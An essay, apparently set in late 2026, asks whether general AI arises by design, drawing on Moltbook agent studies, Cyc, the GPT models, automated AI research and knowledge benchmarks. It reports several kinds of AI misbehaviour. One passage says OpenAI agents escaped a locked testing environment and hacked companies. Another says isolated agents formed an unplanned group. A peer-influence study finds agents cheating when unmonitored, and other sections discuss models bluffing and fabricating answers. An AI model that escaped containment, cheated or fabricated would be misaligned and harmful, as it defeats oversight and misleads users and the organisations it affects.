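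*Taking the redpill* (2011), which reports an experiment in evolving ordinary PC programs, compares antivirus scanners to an immune system that puts malware under constant selection. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, found that changes in malware over 25 years resembled the way one community of plants and animals replaces another after a disturbance, and that competition and antivirus software drove those changes. But a pattern like this can appear when people write the new malware and selection only determines which types last. There still seems to be no well-documented case of malware gaining a complex new function in the wild without a programmer.

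### Moltbook

Programs that people deploy in groups can also produce patterns nobody planned. Trading programs have interacted on financial exchanges for years, each following its own firm's strategy. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) attribute any patterns in these programs' collective behaviour to the people who designed the strategies, because the programs don't reason for themselves. They argue that a real society of AI agents would need a large population of autonomous members that have their own objectives, share rules and keep interacting. They think no such society exists yet.

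Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit whose members are AI agents, at first looked like a thinking machine that nobody had set out to build. Soon after it launched in January 2026, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta confirmed in March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

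Two studies of Moltbook seem to contradict each other. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that the agents behaved much like a human crowd, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the agents barely influenced one another.

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 27 January to 6 October | Launch to 8 February |
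| Posts | 4,189,979 | 290,251 |
| Comments | 19,617,496 | 1,836,711 |
| Agents | 184,909 that posted or commented | 38,830 that posted |
| Main measure | How activity and attention spread across the site | Whether votes and contact changed an agent's later posts |

De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts on Moltbook attracted enormous discussions and most attracted very little, as on human sites. Interest also faded much as it does on those sites, with a ten-hour-old post gaining comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. On Reddit, a discussion ten times as long gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. The researchers excluded posts that spam programs had flooded, which made up 0.8% of posts but held about half of all the comments they had stored.

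Li and colleagues followed individual agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then took ten posts in a row by one agent, picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked where the agent's next ten posts went. If *d* is the distance between the average positions of two sets of posts, then

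net progress = [*d*(next, least popular) − *d*(current, least popular)] − [*d*(next, most popular) − *d*(current, most popular)].

A positive result means the agent moved towards what had earned it votes. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. After commenting on another agent's post, agents also wrote posts that were not measurably closer in meaning to that post than their earlier ones. The researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts, and only one received valid recommendations. The data cover less than two weeks, and the vote test includes only agents with at least twenty posts, so it mostly describes very busy accounts.

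Both studies can be right, because a crowd can show human-like patterns even if none of its members learns anything. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that wrote on a small public wiki and remembered nothing afterwards. When an agent added to an existing page, its chance of choosing a given page was roughly that page's share of the last 100 edits. Each edit moved the page back to the top of the list, where the next agent was more likely to pick it. In a simulation that used this rule and ignored how useful a page was, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. Agents on Moltbook may likewise react to what they see and then carry on posting as before.

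*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same in 1.3 million Moltbook posts. More than 91% of the agents that started a discussion never returned to it. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Agents also regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until Moltbook made upvoting a step on the checklist, so some of what looked like crowd behaviour came from a single set of instructions.

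AI agents can influence one another. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kind of content that earned upvotes. A randomised experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), put agents in teams with a peer that admitted to cheating, behaved honestly or said nothing. In teams without monitoring, 70.0% of agents cheated when the peer admitted to cheating, 64.3% when it said nothing and 59.0% when it behaved honestly. The peer made no difference to the three models that cheated most, and the GPT agents submitted their work before reading the peer's message. Influence seems to depend on whether an agent reads the message while it is still deciding what to do.

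### Human accounts and human text

People were also much more involved in Moltbook than the headlines suggested. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting by themselves. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person telling it to post will make those intervals less regular.

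The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts, divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Ning Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six most widely shared phenomena, including the claims of consciousness and the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

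The method can misjudge individual agents, because one that wakes on schedule but often decides not to post will also leave irregular gaps. After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This gives some support to the classification, but it may only show which agents had attentive owners, who did not necessarily write the posts.

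Even a fully autonomous agent has learned from text that people wrote. The programmer Simon Willison thinks Moltbook's agents were replaying science fiction from their training data, TechRadar reports. A model trained on thousands of stories about machines becoming conscious can write another without being conscious itself. The crowd patterns could also be imitation, since models are trained on many human discussions too. Imitation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the agents' votes did not follow the human pattern, but Moltbook cannot show what a society of machines would do without human examples.

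### A group that nobody planned

People built Moltbook as a place for agents to meet and told them to take part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) and Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* describe a more recent case in which people did neither. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation formed a group and reached results that none had reached alone.

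This is much better evidence of unplanned organisation than anything on Moltbook. It is also the closest real example so far of how a patchwork AGI might form, except that its members were already very capable. OpenAI had deliberately trained the agents to reason, use tools and pursue goals, so the group combined and extended abilities that already existed.

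## What AI projects intended and what they got

The OpenAI agents that formed a group in July 2026 could do so only because people had spent years making them capable. Two earlier projects show how far developers foresaw their results. The developers of both hoped to reach general intelligence eventually. The staff of Cyc wrote knowledge down by hand for forty years and got roughly what they put in. When the researchers behind the GPT models trained networks to predict text, the networks gained abilities that nobody had programmed.

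### Cyc: common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, started Cyc in 1984 because his earlier programs had disappointed him. They searched for discoveries by following rules of thumb, and one, Eurisko, won game tournaments with tactics that other players had not thought of. But according to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, the programs made promising discoveries at first and then stalled once they had exhausted their rules. Lenat concluded that they needed common sense, the many ordinary facts that people seldom state because everyone knows them, and he intended Cyc to supply it.

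Cyc's staff wrote each fact or rule as a statement in formal logic, and software combined the statements to draw conclusions. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example from finance. Cyc found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It combined this with a rule that people who sit together know each other, and flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Somebody had to think of even this obvious rule and type it in, along with millions of others.

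In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. Nine years later, Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Liu's *Cyc* gives the final totals as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is 120 times Lenat's minimum number of rules and twice the labour he estimated.

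Lenat predicted that once people had written enough knowledge into Cyc, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. So even the most determined attempt to design a mind was meant to become a learning system, but it never did. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and criticises the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp. That secrecy makes the verdict a little less certain, because outsiders could test very little. But a system close to general intelligence would have been easy to sell, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes a firm of about 55 people that sold services mainly to pay for more work on the knowledge base.

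Cyc didn't fail for lack of effort. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that Lenat was the first to try really hard to make the symbolic approach work. Cyc was a serious test of whether people can design a mind, though one failure doesn't prove that nobody ever could.

### The GPT models: more than anyone wrote in

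In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. As a by-product, one of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was favourable. The training included no labels showing which reviews were favourable, and the researchers said they were very surprised.

OpenAI then deliberately pursued this surprising result. In *Language Models Are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues wrote that they wanted to move towards general systems that could do many tasks without a hand-labelled dataset for each. They had reason to think that predicting text might be enough, because web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks. For example, a writer might quote a French remark and then translate it into English, or end a long post with "TL;DR"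 ("too long; didn't read") and a summary. A network that predicts the second part from the first has, to some extent, learned to translate or summarise.

OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion weights, on about 8 million web documents and then tested it on tasks without any further training. They prompted it for a summary by putting "TL;DR:" after an article, and for a translation by showing it a few pairs of translated sentences followed by a new sentence to translate. From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. This was far below the 33.5 scored by the best systems that learned without paired sentences. The result still surprised the researchers, because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. When they checked, they found about 10 megabytes of French left, some 500 times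 less than similar research normally used.

The researchers had therefore expected the network to pick up tasks, but not this one. With GPT-3, they stated their expectation in advance. In *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) suspected that larger models would be better at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. To test this, they trained eight models of different sizes. The largest had 175 billion weights and scored 39.2 on French-to-English translation when given examples.

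GPT-3 also learned some arithmetic. Given a few worked examples, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

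No programmer wrote a procedure for learning from examples, and the training penalty measured only how well the network predicted text. Yet by 2020 developers were looking for the ability to learn from examples, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly to see how far such learning would go. Researchers later disputed whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually, but developers were looking for it either way. Translation in GPT-2, by contrast, was a by-product that its developers half expected.

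### How many people were trying

OpenAI said in its charter of April 2018, two months before the first GPT model, that it would attempt to build safe and beneficial AGI directly. DeepMind's founders had set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and one of them, Shane Legg, had helped to popularise the term AGI. It is therefore mostly wrong to cite early language models as general ability that nobody was trying to create. The models were trained to predict text, but their makers had chosen that task as a possible route to something general.

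Many other projects also aimed to build a general AI. Seth Baum searched papers, conference proceedings and websites for *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) and found 45 active projects in 30 countries, including Cyc. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain. When Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020, they found 72 projects in 37 countries, though a more thorough search may account for some of the increase. Most of these projects were small and few contributed much to today's systems, so aiming for general AI was far from enough to achieve it.

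Spending is now much greater. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related work. At that rate, it spends Cyc's entire forty-year budget about every nine hours. Some of the infrastructure serves customers instead of training models, so the total alone doesn't prove what Google's goal is. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview summarised in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that its cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that its frontier AI research could have the computing power. Mathur also reports that AGI remains DeepMind's guiding ambition.

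The technology behind these projects was less deliberate. Its developers could contribute to a general AI without wanting to build one. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. The chips that made large-scale training practical descend from video game processors.

Of the four possible origins, "trained for" best describes the whole path, although many of the individual abilities were by-products. Cyc, the main attempt to design a mind, failed, and there is no example of a machine mind arising spontaneously. If nobody had wanted AGI, similar systems would probably still have arrived as by-products, but later, and it is hard to say how much later. Companies that sell translation and search had good reasons to train language models, and they would probably have made them larger over time. But GPT-3 was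 an expensive bet with no obvious customer, and the people who made it were hoping for more than a translation service.

### Who is the builder when AI helps?

AI now does much of the work of making new AI, which complicates the idea that people build it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company, though parts of the research were becoming automated while humans remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two figures are compatible because an engineer can direct a change in which AI writes every line.

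The remaining share, which agents handled with little or no help, rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). It would reach half of all changes around the start of 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion each month, or in 2030 if it kept growing by the same number of percentage points. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which projection is closer. DeepMind's internal index of Gemini's abilities also rose about 30% faster after 1 April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

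Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, sounded more confident in November. He told the Financial Times that AI models were increasingly helping to develop their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, Mathur reports. He also said Google would keep humans overseeing the process. His remarks do not directly contradict the October report, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models in October and November, and AI can help a great deal without measurably speeding up development overall. But a company's chief has reasons to sound optimistic about its products, so the October measurements are better evidence until Google publishes newer ones.

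Anthropic seems to have gone further. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger gain than the company's progress shows.

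ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found AI still needed human help to make major advances in the most important parts of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning.

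In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

People still decide whether to make a new model and what it should be able to do, but AI now does much of the work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that humans still select the research goals. A company that orders AI agents to produce a better model makes that model as deliberately as if its staff had written the code, although the staff may understand the result even less.

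The case would change if an AI system started to train a successor that nobody had asked for. The successor's origin would not be spontaneous, because the system would have intended it, but no person would have planned it. People would still have made the first system, though they might have had no say in its successor. The usual argument over whether someone must build a thinking machine leaves out this possibility.

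### Can people decline to build it?

If general AI will arise only if people build it, they can choose not to. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had dismissed this option too quickly. She listed valuable technologies that societies have held back, including human cloning, gene drives, geoengineering and nuclear power. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under agreed rules. Grace thought human genetic modification was an especially good example because many countries had barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement among them.

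Her examples show that economic value does not make a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that declines to clone people does not soon fall behind other countries. Biological weapons are a closer match, since a state that gives them up may face a rival that has not. The 1972 treaty banning them had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme.

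This is Vinge's argument that a ban only hands the work to a rival. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* applies it to today's companies, calling a pause untenable because the Chinese developer DeepSeek could easily ignore a request from Washington. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

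Grace denied that AI has to be an arms race of that kind, because the winner of a race to a dangerous machine may be destroyed along with everyone else. A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the danger. Suppose two companies can each rush or pace themselves. Being first is worth 10, being second is worth nothing, and companies that move at the same speed can each expect 5. If either rushes, there is a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out the gains and costs each of them 90. When its rival is pacing, a company gains by rushing only if

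10(1 − *r*) − 90*r* > 5,

which means that *r* is below 5%.

| What the company and its rival do | Company's payoff if *r* = 1% | Company's payoff if *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5 | 5 |
| Company rushes, rival paces | 9 | 0 |
| Both rush | 4.05 | −4.5 |
| Company paces, rival rushes | −0.9 | −9 |

At 1% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both paced. At 10%, a company does best by pacing if its rival also paces, so the companies could keep an agreement if each could see that the other was keeping it.

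The example also shows how such an agreement could fail. The companies may disagree about the risk of disaster, and one that believes it is 1% will rush. A company that believes the risk is 10% then expects −4.5 if it joins and −9 if it stays out, so it joins too. But if a second racer raised the risk from 10% to more than about 15%, the cautious company would do better to stay out.

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for the means to make such an agreement possible. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatories, all at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the number above 1,200 a day later. The signatories wanted the US government to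 help develop tools for slowing down if that became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it shrewd to separate preparing for a slowdown from demanding one. An October 2025 letter had gone much further, calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

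The signatories of the July letter accepted that the competition argument described their situation, but not that it was a reason to give up. Events partly support both sides. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, so a leading company did stop for a time without waiting for its rivals. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Yet METR's data on Anthropic, which run to late October, show that the company was still improving its models about twice as fast as a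 year earlier. Six weeks may be too short for a policy change to affect the data, but nothing in them suggests a slowdown.

Checking an agreement would be difficult. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* cites the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI as a complication for monitoring or enforcing a slowdown. Its size could also help inspectors, since a site with hundreds of thousands of chips and the power supply to run them is hard to hide. This will help less if researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, because more companies and governments will then be able to build such systems, and all of them would have to choose not to.

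A 2019 rule against building general AI might not have stopped anyone from training a network to predict web pages, and GPT-2's developers did not know it would translate French until they tested it. Regulators who want to keep the choice open therefore can't rely on what developers say they are trying to make. They would have to limit things they can measure before and during training, such as the computing power a developer uses and the abilities that appear in tests.

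## How much of human knowledge current AI holds

GPT-2 learned some French from about 10 megabytes of stray French text. Developers now train models on millions of times as much writing, and people sometimes speak as if these models already hold all human knowledge. How close they are depends partly on how much of that knowledge people have written down, and partly on how much of the writing a model can still produce after training.

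### The written record

Nobody can count everything people know, but researchers can estimate how much people have written. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. They assumed 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they reached a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For the whole web, including pages that search engines do not list, they estimated 3,100 trillion.

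The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, but companies often don't disclose the figures for their newest models. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use only 10% to 40% of the web for training, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse.

| Stock of text | Size (trillion tokens) | Share in a 10-trillion-token set | Share in a 36-trillion-token set |
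|---|---|---|---|
| Whole web | 3,100 | 0.3% | 1% |
| Indexed web | 510 | 2% | 7% |
| Useful part of the indexed web | 51 to 204 | 5% to 20% | 18% to 71% |

The shares in the last column are probably too high, because Qwen3's training set included text generated by other models. Even so, developers have used a substantial part of the public text worth using, and Villalobos and colleagues expected them to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

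Books contain far less text than the web. Google counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010. If the average book has 80,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, together they contain 13 trillion tokens, about a fortieth of the indexed web. Google had scanned more than 40 million books by 2019, but copyright stops developers from freely using many of them.

The share of tokens is a poor guide to the share of knowledge. Thousands of web pages give the date of the first Moon landing, while a rare beetle may be described in only one monograph. A training set with 7% of the web's text could therefore contain most of its well-known facts and hardly any of its obscure ones. Text estimates also leave out recordings. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice the text of the indexed web.

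### What no archive contains

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and at twice the speed the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. Scientists also rely on this kind of tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that the successful teams had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

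Language models show that some tacit knowledge gets into text. English speakers say "a big red car", not "a red big car", usually without being able to explain why, and models have learned to do the same from examples. The feel of a laser that is almost aligned comes through much less in writing. Robots may be able to learn some of this through practice or from video, and general models are getting better at controlling robots. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

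In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek described another kind of missing knowledge, that of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipping agent may make a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. The agent could easily write this down, but it would be out of date by the time it reached a central office. Companies now record far more of their operations than they did in 1945, so an AI with access to their systems could learn much of what Hayek's agent knew, though it would learn this from the systems and not from its training.

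Most such records are private. Medical files, company documents and military secrets are human knowledge, but Villalobos and colleagues counted only public text. AI companies also hide their best methods from one another, so each company's models probably lack some of what people know about making models.

Human knowledge includes only what people have already found out. A machine that held all of it would still need experiments or new proofs to learn anything more, and a machine that makes discoveries, as AI systems now do in mathematics, may hold much less of it.

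### How researchers test what models know

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have one indisputable answer. They used GPT-4's responses to help choose questions that would be hard for models. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, and two leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered fewer than 40% of them correctly (*HalluLens*, 2025).

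Some of the original answers were wrong, and some questions repeated others. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 cleaned questions. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *t* the number attempted and *n* the total, then

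F1 = 2*c*/(*n* + *t*).

A model that attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 500 right scores 50%. One that attempts only 600 and gets 450 right scores 56%, although it gives fewer correct answers. The best model in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6%.

Humanity's Last Exam is meant to be much harder. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for it, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Human reviewers saw only the questions that several leading models got wrong, about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submitted. The organisers then removed questions that had errors or were easy to answer with a web search, leaving 2,500. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, early models scored below 10%, and the best score had risen to 54.8% by autumn 2026. But the exam tests reasoning as well as knowledge. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis classified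 half of the 1,000 questions in its refined version as reasoning questions.

Artificial Analysis also runs the test that best separates knowledge from guessing. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The agent removed or rewrote ambiguous questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models answer without search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

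One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a model that says it isn't certain has not attempted the question. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A separate measure, the hallucination rate, is

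incorrect answers/(incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

In November 2025 the best accuracy was 39%, and only three models had a net score above zero. Artificial Analysis later recorded 65% accuracy for Claude Fable 5 on the same questions. In October 2026 it removed the questions that had become too easy and introduced a version with 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. We can work out roughly what the two models did from the published figures and the formulas above.

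| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable could recall more, but Carbon was much better at identifying gaps in its knowledge. A developer can improve one of these abilities without improving the other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 percentage points higher than its predecessor's.

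Fable's 68% does not mean that it holds 68% of human knowledge. All these tests favour questions that earlier models found hard, so the scores underestimate what models know in general. But because the tests also leave out anything without a short, agreed answer in a published source, the scores overestimate how much of all human knowledge models hold.

Models may also hold facts that they fail to recall. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The network held the connection but recalled it more easily in one direction. Larger networks seem to hold more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models whose weights are public.

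### Fabricated answers

A model that lacks a fact can still produce a sentence that looks like one, because pre-training rewards plausible text. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Adam Kalai and others that puts part of the blame on how developers test their models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong or missing answer earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess earns

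*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is above zero only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Developers who train and choose models by ordinary exam scores therefore encourage them to bluff.

Web search makes AI models less likely to make things up, but they still do so often. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test of 950 conversations about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, made things up in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On research questions, searching reduced the share of wrong references from 38.6% to 7%. But in 29.5% of cases the source still did not support what the model had said about it, an error readers would miss if they checked only that the source existed.

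Opus 4.5 is now about a year old, and Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that the problem has shrunk. Carbon scored only 54 out of 100, but most of the missing points came from questions it declined or answered only in part. It was wrong about one time in twenty on questions that Jackson and colleagues intended to be answerable only by experts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) is therefore too harsh in citing that score to call the best models far from consistently reliable at recalling information.

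### Using a fact without being asked for it

Models are less reliable than people at using a fact they know when it becomes relevant. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 models the same factual questions alone and as part of longer requests. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also made the next more likely to be wrong.

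Models can fail in the same way on everyday knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the errors involved looking at images, so they are better evidence of weak visual perception than of missing common sense.

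Knowledge of what people want is harder to test, and much of it is tacit. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely good at hard problems and poor at working out what the user meant, although some of the users he quotes disagree. The model was probably trained on more descriptions of human wishes than any person could read in a lifetime, but if Mowshowitz is right, it often fails to apply them to the person it is working for.

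### Learning after training

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared using current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before its release. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people put between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024 alone, so any fixed model soon falls behind.

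Continuing to train the model can also make it forget what it has already learned. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one, because the new training changed the same weights that had stored the old answers. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new ones or by protecting the weights that matter most for earlier skills, but both methods make it harder to learn from each day's work as it happens. Researchers in continual learning are trying to let a model keep learning without these losses. One such project, *Thomson* (2026), includes SimpleQA Verified among its tests, which would show whether a model had forgotten facts it used to recall.

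For now, models mostly rely on temporary memory and notes. Claude Opus 5 can take in up to a million tokens at once, or about ten books, and use their contents without any change to its weights. Saved reasoning can also make a large difference, as it did to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In a robotics test that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in November, a model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then has to do the task in ten new settings.

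Bostrom's recruit can therefore leave a notebook for the next day. Notes work well for facts such as a customer's address or the location of a file, but less well for tacit knowledge such as an experienced colleague's judgement, which people find hard to write down. They get around the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found, but they do not remove it.

### How close current systems are

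The best models already cover more subjects than any individual. A specialist might beat Fable 5.1 on questions about contract law, but would have little chance on the other 41 topics. With a search tool, a model can also look up most of the public record, including pages too recent to be in its training data. Apart from its errors, such a model comes fairly close to the imagined machine with all human knowledge on questions that somebody knows how to ask.

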